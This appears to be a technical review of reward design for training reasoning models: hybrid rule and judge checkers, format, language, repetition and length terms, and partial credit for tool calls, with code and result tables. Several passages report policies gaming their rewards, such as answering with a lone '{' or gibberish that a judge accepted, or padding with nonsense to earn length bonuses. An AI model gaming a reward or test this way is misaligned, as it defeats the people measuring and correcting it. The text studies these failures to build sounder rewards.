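Rules are reliable when they accept an answer, so both groups kept them and sent only the rejected answers to a model. Huang and colleagues, who call this a hybrid, trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR, a set of mostly competition problems, with Math-Verify as the checker and a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model as the judge. The trained model's best average over six mathematics benchmarks was 57.3%, against 55.0% with the rules alone, and training took 25.7% longer. On general science, where the rules miss more correct answers, a hybrid with a different judge raised the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 41.4% to 45.0%.

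Xu and colleagues trained a judge of the same size, TinyV, to answer "True" or "False" without writing out any reasoning. It increased training compute by only 6%. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 51.8% to 54.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.2% to 60.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

Much of that gain came from one benchmark, which the researchers built from problems with hard-to-check answers. Qwen2.5-7B improved by 10.0 points on that benchmark and by an average of only 0.2 on the other three. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the figures were 6.4 and 1.6. The researchers graded the hard-to-check benchmark with a language model but used Prime Verifier for the other three, where any correct answers that Prime Verifier cannot read would still count as wrong.

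Using a judge brings back the risk of reward hacking. Huang and colleagues tried to improve their hybrid by fine-tuning the judge on about 20,000 examples. On the answers that Math-Verify had rejected, the judge's recall rose from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73. Training seemed normal for about 450 steps, but then the reward jumped while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy fell. The policy had learned to answer with a single "{" or a long run of gibberish, which the judge accepted. These answers were much like the bracket-filled responses that fooled the judge in Ackermann's experiments. The run's best checkpoint averaged 55.6%, barely above training with the rules alone, and accuracy later collapsed.

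Running the rules before the judge gives no protection against gibberish, which always fails the rules and so always reaches the judge. The hybrid protects correct answers from the judge's mistakes, but its false positive rate is at least as high as the judge's rate on the wrong answers that reach it.

Huang and colleagues then tested many judges with nonsense answers and other tricks. The judge from the successful hybrid, which had no special training, accepted empty symbols such as "{" 23.6% of the time, although the policy had never exploited this weakness. They suspect the policy was too weak to find the trick. If so, a run without reward hacking is poor evidence that the same judge will be safe with a stronger policy.

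xVerify, a family of judges that give a verdict without first writing out their reasoning, did far better. Its 3-billion-parameter version accepted at most 1.1% of the answers in any of the six main categories of attack. Used in a hybrid, it gave rewards that stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. Huang and colleagues suggest that a judge's written reasoning gives an attacker more to manipulate. TinyV also answers directly, but Gupta and Joshi note that its false positive rate is unreported, so its resistance is harder to assess.

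### Why a far more accurate judge added 0.8 points

In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared their judge of the same name with Math-Verify as a classifier and as a reward. On a fixed set of labelled responses, the 7-billion-parameter version of xVerify was right 97.5% of the time and Math-Verify 65.9%. But when each served as the reward in training, the resulting policies performed almost equally well. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 73.0% over seven benchmarks with xVerify and 72.2% with Math-Verify, while Llama3.1-8B averaged 61.2% and 60.4%.

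The classification gap overstates the difference in mathematics because the test set also contains multiple-choice, short-answer and classification questions, which Math-Verify is not meant to check. On the mathematics questions alone, the accuracies were 96.4% and 86.7%.

Unlike a fixed set of responses, a policy can also adapt to its checker. If Math-Verify fails to extract a correct answer because it isn't in a box, the policy can learn to use the box. Chen and colleagues saw this and call it reward hacking, because the policy consistently appended \boxed{}. That term seems too harsh when the boxed answer is right, since many prompts include an instruction to box the answer anyway. The run with xVerify started at a higher accuracy and levelled off sooner, as one would expect if the policy trained with Math-Verify spent its early steps learning what Math-Verify could parse.

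A policy can adapt to a checker by rewriting its own answer, but it can't change a reference that the checker can't parse, so the choice of problems matters. Xu and colleagues trained on 5,000 problems that they had selected because the rules produced false negatives on them, which gave TinyV many errors to correct. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that the choice of checker or judge made little difference on DeepScaleR, where many answers are plain numbers. The average result there ranged only from 28.67 to 30.45. The choice of checker or judge mattered much more on a dataset with answers that are harder to verify.

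The paper calls that range of 1.8 points relatively small, while Huang and colleagues call 2.3 points on the same dataset substantial. The two results are closer than the wording suggests.

Chen and colleagues also suggest that their gain was small because the experiment was a proof of concept with policies of limited capacity. Chance may also have played a part. For Qwen2.5-7B, the effect of switching to xVerify ranged from a loss of 1.6 points on one benchmark to a gain of 2.4 on another, so the average gain of 0.8 is weak evidence. Still, the result fits with Huang's fine-tuned judge, which became more accurate on fixed data but less useful in training. It is reasonable to discard bad checkers based on their accuracy on a fixed dataset, but that accuracy is a poor basis for choosing among good ones.

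### Rules for the code

The evidence favours starting with rule-based checks and working first on the text that reaches the parser. Before training, a short audit in Xin's style can cover every reference answer in the dataset.

```python
def audit(references):
    same = [lambda a: a + ".", lambda a: a + "\n", lambda a: f"${a}$"]
    for ref in references:
        for rewrite in same:
            if not equal(rewrite(ref), ref):
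                print("rejected:", repr(rewrite(ref)))
        if ref.isdigit() and equal(str(int(ref) + 1), ref):
            print("accepted:", int(ref) + 1, "for", ref)
```

With the functions above, `audit` stops at the first reference it can't read, which is the right time to discover the problem. A fuller version would add support for fractions, decimals, units and any other notation in the dataset. The following rules cover the rest of the design.

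1. Compare whole numbers exactly. Apply a tolerance only to problems whose reference is a rounded decimal, and choose it from the number of digits that the question asks for.
2. Store the expected unit with each problem, and treat a percent sign as a unit when the question asks for a percentage. Don't delete units that the dataset doesn't mention.
3. Run symbolic comparisons in a separate process with a time limit, so that one strange expression can't stall the whole batch.
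4. Log wrong answers, unreadable answers, timeouts and crashes under different labels, even if all of them score 0. A rise in timeouts may be a fault in the checker or a habit that the policy has picked up.
5. Record the library's version and extraction settings with the results, and keep them fixed during a run. Xin's two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of the equivalent pairs.
6. Read a sample of rejected answers before adding a judge. If most of the false negatives come from punctuation, better normalisation is cheaper and adds no new way to cheat.
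7. If a judge is necessary, send it only rejected answers that pass a basic filter, such as containing a letter or digit and not being many times longer than the reference. The filter would have stopped the lone bracket and probably much of the gibberish. Prefer a judge that gives its verdict directly, and try it on nonsense answers before training.
8. During training, have a person or a different model recheck some of the answers that the judge accepts. Huang and colleagues discovered the hacking because they compared the reward with GPT-4o's verdicts at each checkpoint; the reward curve alone would have looked like progress.

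## Format, length, repetition and language terms in reasoning models

A correctness check scores only the final answer, but a reasoning model may write thousands of words of working first. That working may switch between languages, repeat itself or run to hundreds of words on a simple sum. Developers therefore add reward components for format, language, repetition and length. These take little compute but are much easier to satisfy than correctness, and a policy may improve on them while getting fewer answers right.

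The obvious protection is to give them small weights. This works less well than one might expect because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group. Suppose all sixteen rollouts for a hard problem are wrong, and one of them earns a format point with weight w. Its reward is w, the others get 0, and its advantage is

(w − w/16) / (w·√15/16) = √15 ≈ 3.87

The weight w cancels, so the well-formatted wrong answer gets the same advantage as a lone correct answer would, whether w is 1 or 0.01. The weight matters only in groups where the rollouts also differ on another component. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) reaches a related conclusion from the gradient of the training objective. If a wrong answer earns more in the right format than in the wrong one, the policy tends to exploit the reward on problems it rarely solves but can easily answer in the right format.

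### Format: one pattern or points per tag

A checker can score a format rule, such as the tags required in *DeepSeek-R1*, by testing the whole response against one pattern and returning 0 or 1, or by giving partial credit for each tag. The following code implements both, with "work" and "answer" as the tag names.

```python
import re

TAGS = ["<work>", "</work>", "<answer>", "</answer>"]
LAYOUT = r"\s*<work>.*</work>\s*<answer>.*</answer>\s*"

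def tag_points(text):
    return sum(0.25 for tag in TAGS if text.count(tag) == 1)

def strict_format(text):
    # DOTALL lets the dots match line breaks.
    match = re.fullmatch(LAYOUT, text, flags=re.DOTALL)
    return float(match is not None and tag_points(text) == 1)
```

| Response | Strict pattern | Points per tag |
|---|---|---|
| All four tags in order | 1 | 1 |
| Last closing tag missing | 0 | 0.75 |
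| Answer before the working | 0 | 1 |
| All four tags with nothing between them | 1 | 1 |
| No tags | 0 | 0 |

Awarding points per tag helps early in training. If no rollout in a group matches the whole pattern, the strict check gives them all 0 and the policy learns nothing about format, whereas the tag count still separates a nearly correct response from one with no tags. However, the tag count ignores order. Neither function checks whether a response is empty, so the correctness component has to do that.

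The format score in *ReasonXL* (Gurgurov, Röhr and colleagues, 2026) depends partly on order. It gives 0.1 for an opening tag, 0.3 for a properly closed block of working, 0.1 for a boxed answer and the remaining 0.5 if the working ends before the box appears.

Some designs combine both kinds of check, and the checks can then conflict. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, print the reward code that they used to train small models on GSM8K. It adds up six functions without weights:

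- 2 points for the correct answer
- 0.5 for an answer that is a whole number
- 1 for a "perfectly formatted" response
- 0.5 for a strict pattern with line breaks
- 0.5 for a looser pattern
- a fractional score for correct use of tags

In the three pattern checks, as in the Hugging Face sample, the dots do not match line breaks. The 1-point and looser patterns reject any line break inside a pair of tags, while the strict pattern requires line breaks there, so no response can satisfy all three. The worked example in the training prompt puts every tag on its own line, so it fails the 1-point and looser patterns. A response whose working runs over several lines fails all three.

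This narrows the gap between right and wrong answers. A wrong whole number with its working on a single line earns 2 points before the tag score, while a right answer with several lines of working earns 2.5, assuming the code extracts it properly. Correctness was meant to be worth 2 points, but the right answer leads by only half a point. Kocyigit and Yildirim were studying leaked test questions rather than reward design, so they did not measure how this affected the models. Running the prompt's example through every reward function before training would have exposed the problem.

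Designers have to decide what a badly formatted response should score. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward adds format to accuracy, so a response can earn either one without the other. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's paper on its first reasoning model, describes a gate that gives a response with the wrong format 0 without checking its answer. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) gives such a response −2, while a good answer can earn at most 1. A gate keeps the rest of the code simple because every later component can rely on the tags. But if the pattern that checks the format wrongly rejects a response, a correct answer gets no credit.

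### Language: counting words or classifying the text

DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its working. For its successor, DeepSeek-R1, the developers added a language component:

language score = words in the target language / all words in the working

DeepSeek added the share of chain-of-thought words in the target language directly to the rest of the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this slightly reduced performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer text they can read. For English and Chinese, a few lines of code can approximate the share by checking whether characters are Latin or Chinese.

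```python
def english_share(text):
    # Each Chinese character counts as one word.
    words = re.findall(r"[A-Za-z]+|[\u4e00-\u9fff]", text)
    return sum(w.isascii() for w in words) / len(words) if words else 0.0
```

A score based on the share of English words is easy to inflate with padding. If the working has 90 English words and 10 Chinese ones, it scores 0.9. Adding 100 more English words raises the score to 0.95 without removing any Chinese. The code also can't distinguish English from French, which uses nearly the same letters.

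Mistral and the ReasonXL team instead used fastText, a small program that identifies the language of a whole passage. Mistral's code removes formulas and program code, classifies the problem, the working and the answer separately, and gives a bonus if all three are in the same language. The bonus doesn't grow as the model adds padding, but the classifier may overlook a few foreign words in a long passage.

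Mistral also translated 10% of its English problems into six other languages. *Magistral* reports that the trained model followed the user's language with little mixing, even in languages outside that set. The model solved 73.6% of the 2024 AIME problems in English and between 63.7% (Chinese) and 69.3% (Spanish) in the six translated versions. Mistral suggests that restricting the language of the model's reasoning may explain the gap, but says the gap was roughly similar before training.

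Gurgurov and colleagues wanted models to reason in German, French, Italian or Spanish instead of English. They first trained two small models on translated examples, then applied reinforcement learning with four components:

R = 1.0 · accuracy + 0.2 · language + 0.1 · format + 0.3 · repetition

The language score is 0.6 times fastText's score for the working plus 0.4 times its score for the rest of the response. The repetition score runs from −1 to 0, so a right answer gets at least 0.7 and a wrong one at most 0.3.

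Imitating the translated examples had already moved between 72.5% and 96.5% of the reasoning into the target language, but accuracy had fallen. Reinforcement learning raised that share to 100% in every case. In German and Italian, the final average score on six benchmarks was slightly or clearly higher than the original model's score when reasoning in English. In Spanish and French, it was about 3 points lower for the 3-billion-parameter model and 9 to 12 points lower for the 7-billion-parameter model.

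The 100% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers measured it with fastText, which also supplied the reward. They also did not tune the weights or report a run without the language component, so the experiment can't show how much that component lowered accuracy.

### Repetition: how ordinary algebra gets penalised

A repetition component is meant to stop a policy from filling space by repeating itself. It usually counts n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words or tokens. *Shaping Reasoning Through Rewards*, Pradipta's bachelor's thesis from the University of Groningen, rewards the share of three-word sequences that are distinct. *HAPO* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2025) follows Yeo and colleagues (2025) and subtracts the share of tokens that belong to a repeated sequence. These similar-sounding measures can give very different results.

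```python
from collections import Counter

def trigrams(words):
    return list(zip(words, words[1:], words[2:]))

def distinct_share(text):                 # a reward
    grams = trigrams(text.split())
    return len(set(grams)) / len(grams) if grams else 1.0

def repeated_share(text):                 # a penalty
    words = text.split()
    grams = trigrams(words)
    counts = Counter(grams)
    covered = {i + k for i, g in enumerate(grams) if counts[g] > 1
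               for k in range(3)}
    return len(covered) / len(words) if words else 0.0
```

The line "so x + 1 = 4 and x + 1 is even" has twelve words when split at the spaces. Nine of its ten three-word sequences are distinct, so `distinct_share` returns 0.9. The sequence "x + 1" occurs twice and covers six of the twelve words, so `repeated_share` returns 0.5. There is nothing wrong with the line, because mathematical working has to repeat expressions to manipulate them.

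Huang, Zhang and Cardie gave the penalty a weight of 1.0, so a response made of such lines would lose half the value of a correct answer. They added it to a reward that already favoured short responses and used the combined reward to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model.

| Benchmark | Without repetition penalty | With repetition penalty |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.1% | 73.6% |
| MATH500 | 81.1% | 73.1% |
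| AIME 2024 | 26.6% | 17.7% |
| Average tokens | 3,937 | 3,394 |

The researchers suspect that the penalty was too strong and suggest longer sequences and a smaller weight. The penalty also broke their original reward's guarantee that every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. It can subtract up to a full point for repetition, so a long correct answer can score lower than a short wrong one. They tried only one setting, so the result doesn't show that milder penalties are harmful.

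The ReasonXL penalty covers more obvious faults. It counts sequences of one to five tokens that repeat back to back, any token that makes up more than 15% of the text, and runs of four or more identical characters. The algebra line has no back-to-back repetition, so the loop check would not penalize it. The character check needs an exception for numbers, though, since 10000 contains four zeros in a row.

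### Four ways to score length

A hard cut-off is the simplest length component. Liu and colleagues used one in their experiments that gives 1 point to a response of at most 4,000 tokens and 0 to a longer one. Responses of 4,001 and 8,000 tokens get the same score, so the component doesn't reward shortening a very long response unless it reaches the limit.

A ramp avoids this jump. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, has a penalty that grows linearly as a response approaches the maximum length. Mistral adopted it with a largest penalty of 0.1. For a response of L tokens, a maximum of M and a buffer of B tokens before the maximum, the formula is

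- 0, if L ≤ M − B
- −0.1 · (L − M + B) / B, if M − B < L ≤ M
- −0.1, if L > M

Suppose the maximum is 20,000 tokens and the buffer is 4,000. A response of 18,000 tokens is 2,000 into the buffer, so its penalty is 0.1 · 2,000/4,000 = 0.05. A response of 16,000 tokens has no penalty. *MAGE* (2026), which trains agents on games and other tasks, increases the penalty in the same way but starts at half the maximum length. Its penalty reaches 1 point, which is still small compared with the task reward of 10 for success and −10 for failure.

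Both of these rules apply one limit to every problem, although a hard problem needs more working than an easy one. Another approach is to compare responses to the same problem. The Kimi k1.5 model (2025) used a rule of this type, which penalises the relatively long responses in a batch. A formula of this kind is

s = 0.5 − (L − Lmin) / (Lmax − Lmin)

where Lmin and Lmax are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. Correct responses receive s, and wrong ones receive s only if it is negative, so a wrong answer earns nothing for being short. With lengths of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, correct responses get 0.5, 0 and −0.5, and wrong ones get 0, 0 and −0.5.

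```python
def ramp(length, maximum, buffer, size=0.1):
    into_buffer = (length - maximum + buffer) / buffer
    return -size * min(max(into_buffer, 0.0), 1.0)

def relative_length(lengths, correct):
    low, high = min(lengths), max(lengths)
    if low == high:
        return [0.0] * len(lengths)
    scores = [0.5 - (n - low) / (high - low) for n in lengths]
    return [s if ok else min(s, 0.0) for s, ok in zip(scores, correct)]
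```

This formula exaggerates small differences in length. If the shortest correct response has 1,000 tokens and the longest 1,001, they still get 0.5 and −0.5. Huang, Zhang and Cardie point out another problem with comparisons within a batch: even if all the responses are long, some earn a reward for being relatively short.

Their own method, History-Aware Policy Optimization (HAPO), instead remembers h, the length of the shortest correct response to each problem so far in training. It computes

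f = cos(min(π/2 · L/h, π))

which is positive for responses shorter than h, 0 at h and negative beyond it. A correct response gets f, but never less than −0.7. A wrong one gets f only when it is negative. If h is 500, a correct response of 250 tokens gets 0.71 and one of 1,000 gets −0.7. Until the policy has solved a problem once, the length score for that problem is 0.

### What HAPO cost in accuracy

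HAPO's reward is 1 for a correct answer plus w times the length score. The following results are averages over GSM8K, MATH500 and AIME 2024, with w = 1 for HAPO and w = 0 for training on correctness alone.

| Starting model | Before training | Correctness alone | HAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 64.1%, 7,710 tokens | 66.0%, 5,674 tokens | 62.2%, 3,937 tokens |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 70.8%, 4,764 tokens | 71.6%, 4,355 tokens | 66.3%, 3,205 tokens |
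| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 42.5%, 1,681 tokens | 43.5%, 844 tokens | 41.0%, 694 tokens |

Huang, Zhang and Cardie report that HAPO shortened responses by 33–59% and lowered accuracy by 2–5%, compared with the models before training. Training on correctness alone is a fairer baseline for the length component. It also shortened responses, and it raised accuracy. Compared with that baseline, HAPO used 18–31% fewer tokens and lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 5.3 points.

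Starting from the same DeepSeek model, another method that compares lengths within each batch, as Kimi k1.5 does, reached 62.5% accuracy with 4,856 tokens. HAPO produced shorter responses at about the same accuracy.

Average accuracy fell from 62.2% to 59.6% and 59.0% when the researchers reduced HAPO's length weight w from 1 to 0.5 and 0.1, although a smaller w should have shifted the emphasis from length to correctness. They suspect GRPO's normalisation, but their training setup allows a stronger explanation. They sampled only two responses per problem, and in a group of two, the advantages depend on which reward is higher, not on the size of the gap. HAPO's limits ensure that a correct response always gets a higher reward than a wrong one, and if both are correct or both are wrong, only their lengths decide the order. Changing w from 1 to 0.1 never changes that order, so it doesn't change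 the advantages either.

If the code normalises each pair separately, as the standard formula does, the three weights produce almost identical training signals. The runs are then close to three repetitions of one experiment, and the 3-point spread between them is mostly chance. All three are well below the 66.0% from correctness alone, which makes the accuracy loss more credible, but the experiment provides almost no evidence about the effect of the weight.

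### Magistral's four-part reward

Mistral's design combines format, correctness, length and language. For mathematics, the code applies these rules in order:

1. The response must start with the opening tag for the working, contain exactly one pair of those tags and have a boxed final answer after the working. If it fails, the total is 0 and scoring stops. If it passes, it gets 0.1.
2. A correct answer adds 0.9.
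3. The length ramp subtracts up to 0.1.
4. If the problem, the working and the answer are in the same language, the response gets another 0.1.

| Response | Format | Correctness | Length | Language | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, one language, well within the limit | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Right, mixed languages, at the maximum length | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Wrong, one language, well within the limit | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
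| Wrong, mixed languages, at the maximum length | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong format | 0 | unscored | unscored | unscored | 0 |

The worst right answer scores 0.9 and the best wrong answer scores 0.2, so no combination of secondary components can make up for a wrong answer. A designer can check this on paper before training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's two equally weighted components fail the check if each is worth 0 or 1, because a right answer without the tags ties with a wrong answer that has them.

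Mistral also changed how the training code turns rewards into advantages. The code subtracts the group's mean, then divides by the standard deviation across a much larger batch of rollouts instead of the group's own. A difference of 0.1 between two wrong answers therefore stays about a ninth as large as the difference that correctness makes, and the weights do not cancel in the way described at the start of this section. In a separate test, however, Mistral found no significant difference between this method and normalising within groups, either in benchmark performance or in the growth of response length.

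The length penalty was meant only to signal to the policy that a response was near the maximum length, not to keep responses short. Mistral wanted responses to grow because, in its analysis of a smaller model, reward rose roughly with the logarithm of length. During training, the developers raised the penalty-free length from 16,000 to 24,000 and then 32,000 tokens.

The larger Magistral model went from 26.8% to 73.6% on AIME 2024 with reinforcement learning alone. *Magistral* doesn't compare this reward with versions missing a component, so the result shows that the four components can work together but not that all four are necessary.

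### Competition between length and correctness

Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA studied a length component meant to save tokens. They trained reasoning models for 500 steps on about 40,000 competition-level problems, giving 1 point for a correct answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. They compared ordinary GRPO with their own method, GDPO, which normalises the components separately before adding them.

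The 1.5-billion-parameter policy reached an almost perfect length score within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO, while its correctness score fell. Correctness later recovered, more strongly under GDPO, but under GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps. The average length score stayed near its maximum even then, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed both the drop in correctness and the sharp growth of the longest responses in each batch.

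The researchers tried lower length weights on a 7-billion-parameter policy to break the tie between short wrong answers and long right ones, as in the pen example. At a weight of 0.5, a long right answer scores 1 and a short wrong one scores 0.5, so the reward ranks the right answer higher. Yet reducing the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long responses on AIME by at most 1.3 percentage points, and that share clearly rose only at 0.25.

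Normalisation within the group can't fully explain this, since GDPO gave a similar result even though it applies the weights after normalising each component. Liu and colleagues attribute it to the difference in difficulty between the objectives. The policy can shorten almost any response, but it can't solve a hard problem just because the solution earns a larger reward.

They then made only correct responses eligible for the length point, so a short wrong answer now scores 0. The table gives the results on AIME for the 7-billion-parameter policy.

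| Training | Accuracy | Responses over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length point for any response | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, length point for correct responses only | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length point for any response | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, length point for correct responses only | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the gate, accuracy rose by 3.1 points under GRPO and 4.6 under GDPO, and correctness no longer dropped sharply at the start of training. Weights also became more useful, with the share of over-long responses rising steadily as the researchers lowered the length weight from 1 to 0.25.

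The drawback was more long responses. On MATH, where the policy answers more than 90% of the problems correctly, the over-long share under GRPO rose only from 0.5% to 2.7%. The rise was much larger on AIME, which makes sense because wrong answers are common there and the gate removes any reason to keep them short.

The accuracy gain is less general than the AIME figures suggest. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so 3.1 points is about one problem. Across all five mathematics benchmarks in the paper, average accuracy under GRPO was 68.3% with or without the gate, because small losses on the other benchmarks cancelled the gain on AIME. The gate reliably relaxed the pressure on length, but it raised average accuracy only under GDPO, from 68.9% to 70.3%.

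*Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* links answer score and length more smoothly, by multiplying the score by a length factor between 0 and 1. A useless answer scores 0 at any length, and a good one loses part of its score if it is too long.

### Rewarding longer working

Some designers have the opposite problem, a policy whose reasoning is too short. In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used data from Netflix to train models to make yes-or-no judgements. One task was to decide whether a user's query violated guidelines on sensitive content, and another was to decide whether the title in a response addressed the user's request. The reference answers were human labels.

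Training with only a correctness reward made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write shorter reasoning and judge less accurately on both tasks. The researchers then tried three length components with a target of 1,000 tokens. The scores below are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each of the two answers and averages the results, with a maximum of 1.

| Reward | Query sensitivity | Length | Title relevance | Length |
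|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.805 | about 300 | 0.539 | about 280 |
| Correctness only | 0.749 | about 170 | 0.519 | about 150 |
| Plus a bonus that grows with length | 0.210 | 8,192 | 0.185 | 8,192 |
| Plus a penalty for falling short of the target | 0.760 | about 990 | 0.525 | about 950 |
| Plus a bonus for length if the answer is correct | 0.851 | about 980 | 0.572 | about 960 |

The policy repeated nonsense up to the maximum length with the unlimited bonus, and wrote coherent filler before guessing with the penalty. The last design gives a correct response of L tokens a reward of 1 + 0.0002 · L if L is below 1,000. The bonus is about 0.2 at 980 tokens and disappears at 1,000, which probably explains why the policy settled just below the target.

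The second and third designs produced responses of almost the same length, so length alone cannot explain the difference in accuracy. The two designs differed in whether a wrong answer could earn any reward by being longer. The scores are averages over five runs with a standard deviation below 0.01, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But Dong and colleagues compared the three rewards on one 7-billion-parameter model, with private data from one company. The gain on title relevance over the untrained model was also only 0.033.

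Pradipta's thesis shows what can happen when longer wrong answers earn more reward. It compares three reward designs on Qwen2.5-1.5B, with five training runs per design on 1,000 GSM8K questions. All three designs give a score of 0 to a response with the wrong format.

| Component | Minimal | Cosine-penalty | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Format | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
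| Length, on a cosine curve | none | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Distinct three-word sequences | none | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Words such as "First" and "Next" | none | none | 0.1 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 48.4% | 22.8% | 29.9% |
| Average length in tokens | 287 | 412 | 385 |

The length score rises from 0.8 to 1.8 for correct answers as they approach 500 tokens, and from −0.9 to −0.1 for wrong ones, so longer answers score higher whether or not they are correct. Three of the five cosine-penalty runs collapsed, and the policy produced wordy responses with little content.

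In the cosine-penalty design, a right answer in the correct format scores at least 0.93 and a wrong one at most 0.09, and making a wrong answer longer can add only 0.08 to its total. But Pradipta used GRPO with six rollouts per question, and when all six are wrong, that 0.08 can account for most of the difference between their scores. Normalisation then scales this up to full-sized advantages for the longest responses. Comparing the worst right answer with the best wrong one is still worthwhile, but a designer should also check which responses score highest when every answer is wrong.

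The policy trained with the minimal design used step-by-step markers in 64.9% of its responses, even though it wasn't rewarded for them. The complete design raised this to nearly 100%, but accuracy was lower.

The experiment doesn't support Pradipta's conclusion that simpler rewards work better. The complete design did better than the cosine-penalty design despite having more components. The two more complex designs also share the faulty length component, and the thesis doesn't test their other additions without it. The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁵, fifty times the rate in the HAPO, ReasonXL and Netflix experiments, which may have made collapse more likely. Pradipta also notes the limits of using one small model, one dataset and six rollouts per question.

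## Partial credit for tool calls and database queries

A language model that uses other software has to write in a form the software accepts. To check the weather, it writes a tool call, which names a program and gives values for its parameters. To look something up in a database, it writes a query in SQL, the usual database language. A call may be correct except for the date, and a query may be missing only one condition. The designer of the reward function has to decide whether to give such output partial credit.

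Partial credit is most useful when the policy rarely succeeds. If the policy gets a task right 5% of the time, a group of four rollouts has an 81% chance of containing no success, and a group of sixteen has a 44% chance. The policy learns nothing from such a group under an all-or-nothing reward, whereas partial credit can rank the failures. But most designs assign partial credit by comparing the output with a reference answer, and a good answer may look quite different from the reference.

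### ToolRL's points for each part of a call

Some rewards for tool calls are all-or-nothing. One baseline in *SpaceTools* (2025) earns its point only if the format, the tool name and every argument match the reference. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, instead add up points for the parts. Their format score is 1 if the required tagged fields appear in the right order and 0 otherwise. Their correctness score runs from −3 to 3 and has three ingredients:

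- r_name = tool names in both sets of calls / tool names in either set
- r_param = for each reference call, parameter names in both it and its partner / parameter names in either, summed over the reference calls
- r_value = the number of reference parameters whose values match exactly

A partner is the predicted call that the code pairs with a reference call. If there are n reference calls with k parameters in total, the most a response can earn is S = 1 + n + k, and

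correctness = 6 · (r_name + r_param + r_value) / S − 3

Suppose a user asks for Friday's weather in Paris and Rome. The reference has two calls, `weather(city="Paris", day="Friday")` and `weather(city="Rome", day="Friday")`. The policy writes `weather(city="Rome", day="Friday")` first, then `weather(city="Paris")`, which omits the day. The code tries the possible pairings of the policy's calls with the reference calls and keeps the one with the highest total score.

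| Pairing | Parameter names | Values | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the order written | 1 + 0.5 | 1 + 0 | 2.5 |
| By city | 0.5 + 1 | 1 + 2 | 4.5 |

The tool name adds 1 point, so the response earns 5.5 of a possible 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. Its correctness score is 6 · 5.5/7 − 3 ≈ 1.71, and the format point brings the total to 2.71. Pairing the calls in the order written would have reduced the correctness score to 0, although the order of two weather requests makes no difference to the user.

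The printed formula also has loopholes. If the reference is a single call to `weather` and the policy calls `events` with the same city and day, the policy loses only the point for the tool name. It keeps the other 3 of 4 points and gets a correctness score of 1.5, half the maximum. A similar reward in *ToolSample* (2025) closes this loophole by checking parameter names only when the tool name is right.

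Repeated calls also carry no penalty, because r_name counts distinct names and the other two ingredients count only paired calls. When the city is unclear, a policy could request the weather in ten cities without losing any reward. Extra calls are harmless for a weather tool but can do harm with a tool that sends payments.

### Coarse against fine scoring

Qian and colleagues trained small models on 4,000 examples, with four rollouts per prompt. Their main test was the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, which includes some requests that none of the available tools can handle. This training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 42.0% to 58.4%, while imitation training on the same examples instead lowered it to 36.5%.

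They then made the correctness score coarser in three steps. The first requires exact matches on the set of tool names and on each call's set of parameter names. The second also requires all of a call's values to match, and the third gives credit only if the entire set of calls is right.

| Correctness score | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with partial matches | 46.2% | 53.0% | 44.1% |
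| Exact sets of names | 40.7% | 52.1% | 39.8% |
| Exact arguments for each call | 37.7% | 51.4% | 38.6% |
| All or nothing | 36.7% | 51.4% | 36.0% |

The finest-grained score did best on all three models, but its lead over all-or-nothing scoring was 9.5 points on the smallest Qwen model and only 1.6 on the next size up. The table gives one figure per setting and no measure of chance variation, so I would not conclude much from the smaller lead.

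The subscores only partly support the explanation that finer scores teach a policy to write better calls. For Llama, accuracy on one set of tests of the calls themselves fell from 74.4% to 52.0% under all-or-nothing scoring, which fits that explanation. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same subscore barely changed, from 78.0% to 76.4%, but accuracy at recognising that no tool was relevant fell from 56.4% to 12.2%. Qian and colleagues had not explicitly trained that skill, and better feedback on arguments doesn't obviously explain the difference.

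The models also improved on a test without reference calls, which is some evidence that they learned more than to imitate the references. On Bamboogle, a set of multi-step questions, they could search the web and were scored only on the final answer. Qwen2.5-3B improved from 52.0% to 60.0% and Qwen2.5-7B from 69.6% to 72.0%.

### Fixed against changing weights

The researchers also varied how much format and correctness counted. They expected that a policy might benefit from learning the easy format first.

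| Weighting | Format range | Correctness range | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 to 1 | −3 to 3 | 46.2% | 53.0% | 44.1% |
| Equal maximum | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 39.5% | 51.8% | 42.5% |
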